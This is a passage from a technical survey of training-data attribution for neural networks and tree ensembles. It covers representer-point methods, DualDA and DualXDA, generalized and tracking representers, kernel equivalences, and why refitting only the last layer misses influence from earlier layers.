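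The result on gradient descent assumes fixed features, separable classes and very long training, since the direction of the weights converges slowly. A deep network's features change throughout training, and developers usually stop training long before that direction converges. Yolcu and colleagues cite extensions to neural networks, but these hold only under certain conditions. The theory makes an SVM a reasonable surrogate but doesn't guarantee that it matches a particular network.

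The SVM uses the network's features, including any spurious ones, but not its last layer. It is trained on the labels, so when the network misclassifies a training image, the SVM's loss favours the label over the network's prediction. Using the SVM to explain the network therefore requires measuring how well the SVM and the network agree.

Yolcu and colleagues used cosine similarity to compare the last-layer weights and the logits, and a correlation coefficient to compare the predicted classes. Agreement was high overall, about as high as for the L2 representer. Most measures were highest at C = 0.001. Very large values of C reduced the SVM's accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on Animals with Attributes 2 (AwA2), a newer version of the animal dataset used in 2018.

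None of these measures depends on the overall scale of the logits. An SVM could match the network on all of them even if its leads are around 1 and the network's are around 10. The SVM's shares add up to its own logit, not the network's, so they can at best be read as proportions of the network's logit.

Yolcu and colleagues also tried making the L2 representer sparse by keeping only its largest coefficients, as many as the SVM had support vectors. Agreement with the network fell quickly, although less so on CIFAR-10. Small coefficients can add up to a large part of W, and the researchers did not refit the coefficients they kept to compensate.

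### Tests on classes, wrong labels and planted marks

The main experiments compared nine attribution methods on a small convolutional network for MNIST, a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for AwA2. For each network, the researchers attributed the predicted class of 2,000 test images. Averaged over all the tests, DualDA ranked fourth on MNIST, second on CIFAR-10 and first on AwA2.

The identical-class test checks whether the five top training images have the class that the network predicted. DualDA scored a perfect 1 on AwA2. Apart from the L2 representer, TracIn and one version of influence functions, most other methods scored below 0.2. But DualDA's high score was almost guaranteed, because when features are non-negative, only training images labelled with a class can be excitatory for that class.

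The harder identical-subclass test merges pairs of dissimilar classes, trains a network on the merged labels, and checks whether the top images come from the test image's original class. Reducing C raised DualDA's score from 0.72 to 0.96 on MNIST and from 0.45 to 0.70 on AwA2, but made little difference on CIFAR-10. This makes sense if a small C turns the method into a similarity search.

DualDA also did very well at finding wrong labels on AwA2, where the L2 representer was the only method that did poorly. As with DualView, the difference may be due more to the targets than to the loss, since the SVM used the corrupted labels directly and the L2 layer probably did not. A softmax layer fitted to those labels would have separated the two explanations, but the experiment did not include one.

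For the shortcut test, the researchers added a mark to images in one class, as in their DualView experiments, but this time they used a small box or a frame. A good method should now rank all the marked training images above the rest, rather than just put one of them first. On AwA2, DualDA scored a perfect 1, the L2 representer scored 0.2, and all the other methods scored close to zero.

On MNIST, however, DualDA failed this test at C = 10⁻⁵, 10⁻³ and 10⁻¹, and scored perfectly at C = 10⁻⁹. An experimenter who planted the mark can try several values of C and check which one reveals it, but a user looking for an unknown shortcut has no such check. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied that situation using artificial signals unknown to the user, and found that feature attribution, concept-based explanations and rankings of training points were all ineffective for detecting the signals.

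### Tests that retrain the network

Two further tests rank the training images by their average absolute attribution over the test set and retrain the network on part of the ranking. Training on the highest-ranked tenth should give high accuracy if these images are informative, and training on the lowest-ranked tenth should give low accuracy. These are the accuracies in percent, with the range for DualDA covering six values of C from 10⁻⁹ to 10:

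| Images kept | Dataset | DualDA | L2 representer | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest tenth | MNIST | 41–98 | 98 | 98 |
| | CIFAR-10 | 23–57 | 46 | 69 |
| | AwA2 | 51–87 | 72 | 82 |
| Lowest tenth | MNIST | 53–98 | 77 | 73 |
| | CIFAR-10 | 29–73 | 68 | 45 |
| | AwA2 | 12–66 | 86 | 9 |

DualDA beats the L2 representer in five of the six rows with the best C for each row, but only in the last row with the worst C. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the values of C that did well in one test did badly in the other. Yolcu and colleagues also assume a suitable C for each measure when they state that DualDA was among the top three methods on most measures.

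The low accuracies in the last row may be an artefact of how tied images were sorted. With a large C, most images have an attribution of exactly zero, and a sorting program may leave tied images in their stored order, which could be class by class. Keeping the lowest-ranked 10% of images would then keep only about 10% of the animal classes, and a network cannot learn a class that is missing from its training data. The results for C = 10 roughly fit this explanation, since keeping the lowest-ranked 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of AwA2 gave accuracies of 12%, 26%, 37%, 51% and 62%.

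The best other method in that row was influence functions computed with LiSSA, an iterative estimate of the inverse Hessian. It gave 9% with the lowest-ranked tenth but only 16% with the highest-ranked tenth, so both ends of its ranking seem to have made poor training sets.

In another test, Yolcu and colleagues retrained networks on random subsets of the training data and checked whether the summed attributions of each subset predicted the new outputs. This test is more relevant to the effects of removing training examples. DualDA ranked third on AwA2, which is respectable for a method that divides a score among the training examples.

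### Sparsity, speed and memory

With C = 0.1 on AwA2, 0.1% of the training images accounted for nearly all of DualDA's attribution. The L2 representer's positive attributions were slightly more concentrated than DualDA's at C = 0.00001, because most well-fitted images have tiny coefficients, but its negative attributions were much more spread out.

DualDA took 0.2 to 4 milliseconds per test image, whereas LiSSA took 35 minutes on AwA2, even when it used only the last layer. The paper's largest speedup, a factor of 4.1 million, was over LiSSA on CIFAR-10. DualDA was 175 to 520 times as fast as the fastest version of influence functions when preparation time was included.

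The gain over the L2 representer is smaller because both methods refit one layer and then compute inner products. DualDA can save memory by storing feature vectors only for the support vectors. Its stored data took up 370 to 1,750 times less space than TracIn's. Standard SVM training is hard to run in parallel and can be slow on large training sets, but Yolcu and colleagues report that stopping training early still works well.

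### From training images to pixels

Even a short list of training images does not show which parts of each image matter. A photograph may be influential because of an animal's face or because of the grass behind it.

Yeh and colleagues took a first step in 2018 by differentiating both sides of the last-layer theorem with respect to the input:

∂zⱼ/∂x = Σᵢ αᵢⱼ ∂(φ(xᵢ)·φ(x))/∂x.

The left side is an ordinary sensitivity map, which shows how strongly each pixel affects the logit. The right side splits it into one map per training example. For a test image of a zebra, the full map focused on the face. Among the four most influential training images, the one with the clearest face produced the map that focused most on the face, while the maps from the others gave more weight to the background. For a moose, three training images showed the body clearly, and their maps highlighted the animal. A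 fourth had more background, and its map highlighted the animal less.

These maps lie on the test image, so they do not show which part of the training image matters. They also add up to the gradient of the logit rather than the logit itself. The gradient measures how small changes in the pixels affect the logit.

Yolcu and colleagues address both points with XDA, the second half of DualXDA. It uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a score backwards through a network and divides it among the inputs at each layer, approximately preserving the total. Suppose a training example has the feature vector (2, 1), the test input has (1, 3), and the coefficient is 0.1. The representer value is 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5, and the first feature contributes 0.2 and the second 0.3. XDA passes the 0.5 back through the feature extractor twice, once to the pixels of the test image and once to those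 of the training image. The test-image maps for all the training examples add up to approximately the propagation map for the whole logit.

In one example from AwA2, the network correctly labelled a wolf, but the overall map showed its eyes and snout as evidence against "wolf". The strongest inhibitory images all showed foxes, and their maps also highlighted the eyes and snout. The network had apparently learned to associate this kind of face more with foxes.

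In an example similar to the antelopes mistaken for deer, the most inhibitory training image for a dalmatian showed a dalmatian next to a collie but was labeled "collie". The XDA map marked the dalmatian in that image as the part that counted against the prediction. A reviewer of the 2018 paper had asked for this kind of map.

To test the maps, Yolcu and colleagues erased parts of a handwritten 2. Three of its top five training images shared its upper arc. Erasing the arc reduced the attributions of those three by about 67% and those of the other two by about 51%. Erasing the base reduced them by about 60% and 70%, respectively. The changes went in the predicted direction, but the differences were modest and the test used a single digit. The maps also depend on the propagation rules, which differ between layers, so another set of rules would divide the same representer value differently.

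Bacha and George produce similar maps without representer values. They measure a training image's influence by the cosine similarity between its loss gradient and the test image's, then differentiate this score with respect to the training pixels. In one demonstration, a training photograph contained a person and a dog, and the map highlighted the person when the test image showed a person and the dog when it showed a dog.

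Bacha and George's pixel maps are still gradients, and they note that some saliency methods give similar maps even after the network's parameters are randomized. They therefore also masked parts of training images and retrained the network. This is a better check on what the network learned from those pixels, because it changes the training data instead of only redistributing a score.

### An application to gorilla photographs

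Nolting and colleagues combined these methods in a study of gorilla photographs. Their network identifies individual gorillas by comparing feature vectors and has no class scores for the last-layer theorem to decompose. They therefore fitted linear classifiers for sex and age to the network's internal activations, using either L2-regularized logistic regression or an SVM. They computed representer values for these classifiers and used DualXDA to trace selected values back to pixels.

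The researchers trained the classifiers with the required penalty, so they did not need a surrogate that might differ from a given last layer. For the SVMs, they took the support vectors as the examples that make up the classifier. For logistic regression, where no attribution is exactly zero, they took the smallest set of images that accounted for 90% of the total attribution.

The shares explain the sex classifier, and a separate experiment linked the classifier to how the network identifies individuals. The researchers moved the network's activations along the classifier's direction, then searched for the other gorillas most similar to the result. In a significant fraction of searches, the results changed to gorillas of the opposite sex, so the network seems to use this direction when comparing animals.

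The pixel maps also suggested that the classifier uses infants as a shortcut for identifying females. In some photographs of females nursing an infant, part of the evidence for "female" lay on the infant. This cue is sensible in the dataset, but it could mislead the classifier when an infant sits near a male. Masking the infant and measuring the change in the score would show how much the classifier relies on it.

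## Other kernels, and coefficients collected during training

The L2 representer, the high-dimensional representer and DualDA all score a training example by multiplying its kernel similarity to the test input by a coefficient that is the same for every test input. In *Sample based Explanations via Generalized Representers*, Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar call any attribution of this form a generalized representer. They derive the form from a set of axioms, then try other kernels and other ways of finding the coefficients.

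### Five axioms and a theorem

Write s(i, x) for the score of training example i when a method explains the model's output on x. Since x may itself be a training example, s(i, j) is example i's score for example j, and s(i, i) is its score for itself. The axioms are:

- Self-explanation: if an example's score for itself is zero, its score for every input is zero.
- Symmetric zero: take two examples whose scores for themselves are not zero. If s(i, j) is zero, so is s(j, i).
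- Symmetric cycle: multiplying the scores around any loop of training examples gives the same product in both directions. For three examples, s(1, 2)·s(2, 3)·s(3, 1) = s(1, 3)·s(3, 2)·s(2, 1).
- Continuity: a tiny change in the input changes the scores only slightly.
- Irreducibility: for any group of training examples, the matrix of their scores for one another has a determinant of zero or more.

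The theorem states that a method satisfies all five exactly when s(i, x) = αᵢK(xᵢ, x) for some coefficients αᵢ and some continuous kernel K.

The symmetric cycle axiom does most of the work. If scores have this form, both products contain each example's coefficient once and the same similarities, so they are equal. To go the other way, choose a reference example r and set the coefficient of every other example i to s(i, r)/s(r, i). The axiom guarantees that a detour through other examples would give the same coefficient. Dividing each score by its example's coefficient then leaves a similarity that is the same in both directions. (The published proof defines the coefficient as the inverse of this ratio, but its later steps need the ratio given here.)

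The proof covers only pairs of training examples. Extending the result to a new input requires assuming that the axioms would still hold, with the same scores, if that input were added to the training set.

### Reasonable methods that break the axioms

TracIn can violate the symmetric cycle axiom. Suppose it uses two checkpoints. At the first, three training examples all have similarity 1 to one another and a coefficient of 1. By the second, the network has learned to distinguish example 3 from the other two, so its similarity to them is 0. Only example 1 still has an error, so its coefficient is 1 and the other two are 0. Then s(1, 2) is 1 + 1 = 2, while every other score between two different examples is 1. The product of the scores around the loop is 2 in one direction and 1 in the other. The scores break the axiom because both the coefficients and the similarities changed during training,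 not because the scores are faulty. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar therefore describe TracIn as an extension of their framework that uses several kernels.

A method that credits only the two training examples nearest to the input violates symmetric zero. Suppose the examples lie at 0, 1 and 3 on a line. The two nearest to 3 are 3 itself and 1, but the two nearest to 1 are 1 itself and 0. So the example at 1 gets credit when the input is 3, but the example at 3 gets none when the input is 1. The method also violates continuity, because the scores jump when the input's two nearest examples change.

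Taken literally, the irreducibility axiom excludes the L2 representer, which the paper presents as its first instance. For a group of one, the determinant is the example's score for itself, so the axiom requires that score to be nonnegative. But when the last layer is fitted to labels, every training image of a dog has a negative coefficient for "horse", and therefore a negative score for itself on that class. The proof needs a weaker condition, which applies the determinant test to the similarities after dividing out the coefficients. This condition repairs the theorem, but it comes close to assuming a kernel from the start.

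The axioms also allow either shares or removal effects. In a linear model with squared error, the exact effect of removing example i is rᵢφₜ·H⁻¹φᵢ/(n(1 − hᵢ)). This too is a coefficient, rᵢ/(n(1 − hᵢ)), times a kernel similarity, φₜ·H⁻¹φᵢ.

### When the scores can add up to the output

A sixth axiom, efficiency, requires the scores to add up to the model's output. Removal effects generally don't add up this way. Together, the six axioms imply that f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢK(xᵢ, x), so the model's output must be a weighted sum of the similarities between x and the training examples.

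With the last-layer kernel, the network's output can be written exactly as a weighted sum over training examples when each row of W is a weighted sum of training feature vectors. Fifty thousand images with 512 features will usually permit this for any W, because their feature vectors span all 512 dimensions. It can fail if there are fewer training examples than features, or if the layer has a bias. In those cases, Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar use the closest function that has the required form, which they find by fitting a penalized surrogate to the model's outputs. The penalty leaves a small gap between the surrogate and the model even when an exact match exists.

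Efficiency and continuity conflict for some models. A decision tree's output jumps when an input crosses a threshold, so it cannot equal a sum of finitely many continuous scores, which is always continuous.

More than one attribution is possible even if we also require efficiency, meaning that the attributions add up to the output. In a squared-error model, representer values and the effects of changing each target to zero both meet this requirement, and both have the form of a coefficient times a kernel.

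### Many coefficients for one function

Even with a fixed kernel, the coefficients are not unique if the matrix of training similarities is singular. In the one-weight model, the training features are 1 and 2, so the matrix has rows (1, 2) and (2, 4) and maps the vector (2, −1) to zero. The earlier fit to the targets gave coefficients of −2 and 2, and the fit to the given network's outputs gave 0.4 and 0.8. These pairs differ by 1.2 times that vector, so both fits produced the same function.

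In general, if the similarity matrix K maps a vector v to zero, the function Σᵢ vᵢK(xᵢ, x) has squared size vᵀKv = 0, so it is zero for every input, including new ones.

The penalty depends on the squared size of the function, αᵀKα, which is the same for all of these sets of coefficients, so it doesn't directly determine which set to use. But for a convex loss, the penalty makes the fitted function unique, so the derivative of the loss on each training example is unique too. The last-layer theorem uses these derivatives as the coefficients, which gives a single set for a given loss and targets.

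### Three ways to find coefficients

Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar compare three sources of coefficients. The L2 representer takes them from a fitted surrogate, as described earlier.

A faster option is to skip the refit and use the given network's own loss gradient, αᵢ = −∂Lᵢ/∂f(xᵢ), but this can change a coefficient's sign. The argument for the substitution is that the surrogate's outputs are close to the network's, and the network's are close to the labels. However, a coefficient is a small difference between an output and a label, so even a small change in the output can reverse its sign. With the unpenalized weight of 2.4, the one-weight model has errors of −2.4 and 1.2, while the surrogate's coefficients were 0.4 and 0.8. For a new input with feature 3, the scores become −7.2 and 7.2. They add up to zero instead of the model's output of 7.2, as last-layer scores always do at a stationary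 point of an unpenalized loss. These scores can therefore rank training examples but can't break an output down into the examples' contributions.

The remaining option is to collect the coefficients during training. Suppose the features are fixed and gradient descent trains the last layer. For every example in the batch, each step adds a multiple of its feature vector to the weights. The multiple for the i-th example is −(η/b)∂Lᵢ/∂f(xᵢ), where η is the learning rate and b the batch size. Summing an example's multiples over all steps gives its coefficient, and Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar call the result a tracking representer.

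No stationary point is necessary, because the final weights always equal the initial weights plus the sum of all the steps. Start the one-weight model at w = 0 and train it without a penalty on both examples at once, with η = 0.2. Each step then halves the distance to 2.4. For the input with feature 3, the shares are:

| Steps | Weight | First example | Second example | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
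| 2 | 1.8 | −0.36 | 5.76 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 2.398 | −5.76 | 12.95 | 7.19 |
| 100 | 2.4 | −70.56 | 77.76 | 7.2 |

After two steps, the weight is still 25% below its final value, but the shares add up exactly to the model's output. With a weight of 1.8, the earlier formula for penalized models gave shares that added up to 9 instead of 5.4.

The last row shows a drawback, which is that the shares depend on how long training lasted. The model cannot fit both examples, so each step near the end adds about −0.24 to one coefficient and 0.12 to the other. These additions cancel in the weight but accumulate in the shares. In a network that fits its training data almost perfectly, the errors shrink, so the shares change more slowly.

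An L2 penalty stops the drift. At each step, it multiplies the weights, and so every coefficient collected so far, by 1 − 2ηλ. The coefficients settle when this shrinkage balances the new additions, at αᵢ = −(1/(2λn))∂Lᵢ/∂f(xᵢ), which is the coefficient in the last-layer theorem. With λ = 0.25, the collected coefficients approach −2 and 2, and the contribution of the initial weights fades to zero. For fixed features, the L2 representer is therefore the long-run limit of a tracking representer trained with the penalty.

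### The exact dual form of a trained layer

In a real network, the features change while the last layer is learning. An exact sum must then use each example's feature vector as it was at every step. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, study this version, which goes back to work on the perceptron by Aizerman and colleagues in 1964. For any linear layer trained by gradient descent,

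Wx = W₀x + Σₜ (xₜ·x) eₜ.

Here x is the layer's input, W₀ holds the initial weights, and t indexes every presentation of a training example. The layer's input at presentation t is xₜ, and eₜ is minus the learning rate times the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The equation also holds for hidden layers. The separate term W₀x is not attributed to any training example. If x is orthogonal to every xₜ, the layer's output is just W₀x.

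This exactness requires a lot of storage. Irie and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers on MNIST for 3,000 steps of 128 images, or 384,000 presentations of training examples. They had to store about 920 million numbers for the layer inputs, although the network had only about 1.3 million weights. The method also cannot explain a network if nobody recorded its training.

Their experiments looked only at the similarities xₜ·x and left out the error signals, the other factor in each term, so they do not test the full attributions. For one image of a 6, some training images of 0s were at least as similar as the 6s. Totals by class were more informative. In the last layer, the class with the largest total similarity matched the network's prediction for 84.7% of correctly classified images and 60.1% of misclassified ones.

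In another experiment, the network was trained on MNIST and then on Fashion-MNIST, and its accuracy on MNIST fell from 97% to 45%. The sum still contained all the MNIST terms, and leaving out the Fashion-MNIST terms in every layer would restore the earlier network. In one case, the network read a handwritten 1 as a 3, and the last layer's total similarity was largest for training images of dresses, which are labelled 3 in Fashion-MNIST.

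### Following all the parameters

A deep network's output is nonlinear in its parameters, but it changes almost linearly over a small enough step. A step on example i changes f(x) by about −η(∂Lᵢ/∂f(xᵢ)) ∇f(xᵢ)·∇f(x), where ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to all the parameters. The inner product ∇f(xᵢ)·∇f(x) is the neural tangent kernel.

*Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (2020) adds up these changes for infinitely small steps. The final model's output equals the initial model's output plus a sum over training examples. Each example contributes a coefficient times a "path kernel", which is the tangent kernel integrated over training. The coefficient is an average of the loss derivative, weighted by the tangent kernel between the example and the input, so it varies with the input, unlike the coefficient of a generalized representer.

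*An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (2023) handles steps of ordinary size by writing the network as a sum of kernel machines, one for each step. It takes a training example's features from the start of the step, and those of an input being explained from the whole step. The same example therefore has different features depending on whether it is being trained on or explained, and the construction needs an extra indicator of the role to qualify as a kernel. *ExPLAIND* (2025) derives a similar decomposition for AdamW, where the difference is larger because each step also depends on earlier gradients. An exact account of how training produced a modern network's output therefore need not have the symmetry that the axioms require. Nor does it generally give each example a single fixed coefficient, since that requires the gradient of the example's loss with respect to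 the output to stay constant throughout training, which is hardly true of a network that is learning.

Tracking representers simplify this by using the same kernel for every step. In their experiments, Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar also collected the coefficients while training the original network, instead of from a separate fit with fixed features, so the sum is no longer exact. They trained the text networks with Adam, whose steps do not match the formula for the coefficients.

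### Where the L2 representer fits

The gradient of a logit with respect to its own row of last-layer weights is φ(x). The tangent similarity is therefore the last-layer similarity plus a contribution from each earlier layer. These contributions can be negative even when all the features are non-negative, so a training example's label no longer determines the sign of its score.

The influence kernel, ∇f(xᵢ)·H⁻¹∇f(x), also uses gradients but corrects them for curvature. These choices place the main methods as follows:

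| Method | Coefficients | Kernel |
|---|---|---|
| L2 representer | Fitted surrogate | Last-layer features |
| High-dimensional representer (sparse) | Loss gradient of the penalized model | Features weighted by \|θⱼ\| |
| Influence functions, for an output | Loss gradient of the given network | Influence kernel |
| Tracking representer | Collected during training | Any |

RPS-LJE does not fit in the table because the value it gives each training example is generally not one coefficient times one kernel. That value is the sum of an influence term and an equal share of the logit.

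### Kernels for tree ensembles

Random forests and gradient-boosted trees have no last layer and no useful gradients. Brophy and Lowd (2020), in *TREX*, instead build feature vectors from the paths that inputs take through the trees. Suppose an ensemble has two trees, the first with leaf values 5 and −2 and the second with 3.8 and −1. Input A reaches the first leaf of both trees, so its score is 8.8. Input B reaches the first leaf of the first tree and the second leaf of the second, so its score is 4. Three kernels compare them:

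| Kernel | Features of A | Features of B | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeafPath | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 1 |
| TreeOutput | (5, 3.8) | (5, −1) | 21.2 |
| LeafOutput | (5, 0, 3.8, 0) | (5, 0, 0, −1) | 25 |

LeafPath counts the leaves that two inputs share, and LeafOutput weights each shared leaf by its squared value. TreeOutput also compares inputs that reach different leaves of the same tree. The ensemble's score is linear in each kernel's features, as a logit is linear in φ(x).

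Brophy and Lowd then fit a kernel logistic regression or an SVM to the labels that the ensemble predicts, mostly using the LeafOutput kernel. LeafOutput similarities are never negative, so the predicted label of a training example determines the sign of its contribution, as in networks with non-negative features.

They tested the explanations by planting an error in a dataset of personal incomes. They kept 98 people aged 17 in the training set and relabelled 83 of them as earning over $50,000. The ensemble then wrongly predicted a high income for a 17-year-old in the test set. The training examples with high similarity to this person included 97 of the 98, and they pushed the prediction strongly towards a high income. On the largest dataset, with about 300,000 people, an explanation took 5 seconds after half an hour of preparation, compared with over eight hours for influence functions adapted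 to trees.

A larger comparison was less favourable to representers. In *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees*, Brophy, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) tested eight methods on 22 datasets with four implementations of boosted trees. They recommend BoostIn, a version of TracIn for trees, as the default, although two of them had developed TREX. Leave-one-out retraining reliably found the single most influential example but was poor at finding influential groups, partly because removing one example often changed the structure of the trees. TREX and BoostIn treat that structure as fixed, much as the L2 representer treats a network's features as fixed.

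### Deletion tests on small networks

In 2023, Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar compared combinations of coefficients and kernels on convolutional networks with three layers. Each network separated two classes, such as handwritten 1s and 5s, aeroplanes and cars, toxic and harmless comments (Toxicity), or world and sports news (AGnews). The researchers removed up to 10% of the training examples, starting with the most negative scores, and retrained. These are the AUC-DEL₋ results, where higher is better:

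| Coefficients and kernel | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Toxicity | AGnews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 representer | 2.51 | 1.65 | 0.37 | 0.86 |
| Collected, last-layer kernel | 3.44 | 2.26 | 1.34 | 2.14 |
| Collected, tangent kernel | 3.52 | 3.26 | 2.08 | 2.56 |
| Collected, influence kernel | 3.66 | 3.46 | 0.42 | 0.92 |
| Influence functions | 2.56 | 3.02 | 0.26 | 0.75 |
| TracIn | 4.20 | 2.84 | 1.59 | 2.18 |
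| Random removal | −0.50 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.19 |

The first two rows use the same kernel, so the difference between them comes from the coefficients alone. Changing the coefficients accounts for 92% of the gap between the L2 representer and the third row on MNIST, 38% on CIFAR-10, 57% on Toxicity and 75% on AGnews. Changing the kernel accounts for the rest, which on MNIST is only 0.08, well within the margin of error of about 0.5.

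These percentages depend on which change is made first. With coefficients from a fitted surrogate, the tangent kernel scored worse than the last-layer kernel on MNIST (1.88 versus 2.51) but better on CIFAR-10 (2.27 versus 1.65). On CIFAR-10, each change adds about 0.6 if made first and about 1.0 if made second.

The comparison of coefficients is also confounded, because the surrogates were fitted to the network's outputs, whereas the collected coefficients measure errors on the labels. The coefficients from the final network's loss gradient also use labels, and with the tangent kernel they scored 2.41 on MNIST and 2.81 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 score is about halfway between those of the surrogate and collected coefficients. A last layer fitted to the labels would have shown how much of the L2 representer's worse performance came from fitting outputs instead of labels, but the researchers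 did not test one. They suggest that collected coefficients do better because gradients become small and uninformative once training has converged.

The influence kernel did badly on text, scoring 0.42 and 0.92, while the plain last-layer kernel scored 1.34 and 2.14 with the same coefficients. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar attribute the poor result to computing the influence kernel for the last layer only. The plain kernel has the same restriction, so the estimated inverse Hessian is a more likely cause.

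Collected coefficients suit a developer who is about to train a network, because they require storing only one number per training example and class, and no checkpoints. They are no use for a network that someone else has already trained. The tests covered only two-class problems and small networks, so they are weak evidence of how the methods would rank on a large model.

### Which kernel reproduces the network

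In *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks*, Engel, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested kernels on larger networks by measuring how well a surrogate built on each kernel matched the original network. They fitted a coefficient for every training example and class, then compared the surrogate's probability for the correct class with the network's. They used a rank correlation because they consider the ordinary correlation in the 2018 paper misleading.

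For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the rank correlation was 0.63 with the last-layer kernel and 0.78 with a tangent kernel. For the language model BERT, trained to judge whether sentences are grammatical, the figures were 0.52 and 0.81. All these surrogates were within 0.3 percentage points of the original network's accuracy, so comparing accuracies would not have revealed the difference. The tangent kernel was a simplified version that sums the contributions of the classes and divides by the lengths of the gradients. Much of its advantage depended on that division, without which its correlations fell to 0.66 for ResNet-18 and 0.5 for BERT.

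The kernels differed more sharply in a test on poisoned data. Engel and colleagues put a yellow square on a tenth of the training images and changed their labels to a single class. They then flagged a test image as poisoned if at least three of its five most similar training images were poisoned. Every kernel except the last-layer one was almost perfect. For the last-layer kernel, the paper lists a precision of 1.65% and a recall of 50.61%, a combination that is impossible under the usual definitions when there are as many clean images as poisoned ones. If the two numbers are swapped, the kernel caught fewer than 2% of the poisoned images, and about half of the images it flagged were clean. The test used only similarities, so coefficients could not have made up for a poor kernel.

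Computing the tangent kernel took 389 hours for the ResNet and 1,200 for BERT. Projecting the gradients onto 10,240 random directions cut this to about an hour and 22 minutes. Agreement barely fell for BERT and dropped from 0.78 to 0.74 for the ResNet.

In the examples that Engel and colleagues examined, the top training images had little weight in an attribution compared with the many ordinary ones combined, and the researchers warn that showing only the top few can mislead. Their low weight is partly a result of the choice of kernel, whose normalization spreads the attributions out, but it still matters to anyone who uses these kernels to pick a few images to show a user.

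### Kernels over training sets

Recent work also uses kernels to measure how training examples affect a prediction's uncertainty, rather than their share of the output. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* uses the tangent kernel of a trained network to build a Gaussian process, a model that gives an uncertainty with each prediction. A group of training examples scores highly if removing it would make the prediction more uncertain. The score ignores labels and has no sign, so it cannot separate excitatory from inhibitory examples. But it can account for redundancy, because removing one of two near-duplicates hardly increases the uncertainty.

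*Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (Zhang, Duan and Zhang, 2026) applies a kernel to training sets instead of inputs. It represents each selection of training tasks as a list of ones and zeros, and treats two selections as similar if their lists differ in few places. A kernel regression then predicts the test loss of training on any selection. The classical representer theorem still applies, but its coefficients now belong to the sampled training runs. The method scores a task by comparing the predicted losses with and without it.

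The kernel surrogate can represent effects that are not additive, such as those of the redundant points in the ten-point example. A linear surrogate gives each point a single fixed effect, so it cannot represent an effect that grows as similar points are removed. Across the paper's experiments, the kernel surrogate's scores correlated 25% more strongly with leave-one-out retraining than those of linear surrogates and influence functions.

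*Structured Kernel Surrogate Models for Multimodal Attribution* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to records with several parts, such as a satellite image of a road and a table of traffic figures. Its kernel multiplies a similarity between the sets of included records by similarities between the parts kept in each. This product is not automatically a valid kernel, and the proof that it is valid requires the first similarity to fall fast enough as the selections diverge. The surrogate ranked the losses of different selections better than influence functions, TracIn and TRAK, with a correlation 57.8% higher than that of existing methods. Using its scores to choose the most useful fifth of the images raised average accuracy by 1.93% over the baselines.

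Both kernel surrogates require the test loss for many selections. To avoid retraining for each one, both methods approximate the network as linear in its parameters around their trained values. In the 2026 study of training tasks, this approximation had an average error of 0.4% to 2.4%.

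## What attribution to the last layer misses

The last-layer theorem treats the feature vectors φ(x) as fixed. Training examples also shape the layers that compute those vectors, but representer values don't include this contribution.

When a last layer is fitted to new data, the sum has no terms for the examples used in pretraining, the network's first and longest stage of training, even though those examples can determine the sign of the score. Suppose a feature extractor outputs a single number, which measures either the shape of the animal in a photograph or the brightness of the background, depending on what the network learned in pretraining. A developer then fits a last layer to one new photograph, for which both measurements are 1 and the target is 2. With half the squared error as the loss and λ = 0.5, the weight and the photograph's coefficient are both 1, whichever measurement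 the extractor uses. For a test photograph with shape 3 and background brightness −3, the score is 3 with the shape extractor and −3 with the brightness extractor. In both cases, the method attributes the whole score to the new photograph.

When a developer takes an image network pretrained on a million photographs and refits its last layer on 200 photographs of two bird species, the representer sum has 200 terms, one for each bird photograph. The pretraining photographs have no terms, even though they are largely why two birds have similar feature vectors. That similarity counts towards the bird photographs' shares instead.

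Even when the sum includes the whole training set, an example gets less credit the better the earlier layers have learned it. An unusual photograph may have a large loss early in training, until the earlier layers change enough to give it a feature vector like those of the rest of its class. If the network finally gives its label a probability of 0.999, and 2λn = 100, its coefficient is only 0.00001.

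Hammoudeh and Lowd likewise object that a method that uses only the last layer can miss influence visible in other layers. The theorem also applies to a hidden layer, but only to that layer's pre-activations. Garima and colleagues add that a stationary point is harder to compute for lower layers. The tangent kernels in the previous section include every layer but require much more computation.

### Refitting the last layer and retraining the network

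Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measured how much influence passes through the earlier layers. They trained 4,000 copies of ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in 100 classes, giving each copy a random 70% of the data. For each training image, they compared the copies trained on it with the rest. The image's memorization score was the percentage of the first group that labeled it correctly minus the percentage of the second, so 90% and 30% gave a score of 0.6.

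They then tried a shortcut. They trained one network on all the data, stored its feature vectors, and fitted 4,000 new last layers to random 70% subsets. This cut the training time by a factor of 720, but the results were very different:

| | Whole network retrained | Last layer refitted |
|---|---|---|
| Images with a memorization score above 0.25 | 18,099 | 38 |
| Test accuracy using 70% of the data | 72.3% | 75.8% |

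A network trained on all the data had an accuracy of 75.9%. Leaving out 30% of the images when training the whole network therefore lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, but leaving them out only when training the last layer lowered it by just 0.1.

The stored features came from a network trained on every image, including those later withheld from the last layer. A new last layer could therefore label a withheld image correctly because the image's feature vector was already close to those of other images in its class. The last layer had over 200,000 weights, so a lack of parameters does not explain the result.

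Checking a representer explanation by deleting training images and refitting only the last layer can be misleading. An image may seem dispensable after the refit even though the full network, if trained without it, would misclassify it and similar images.

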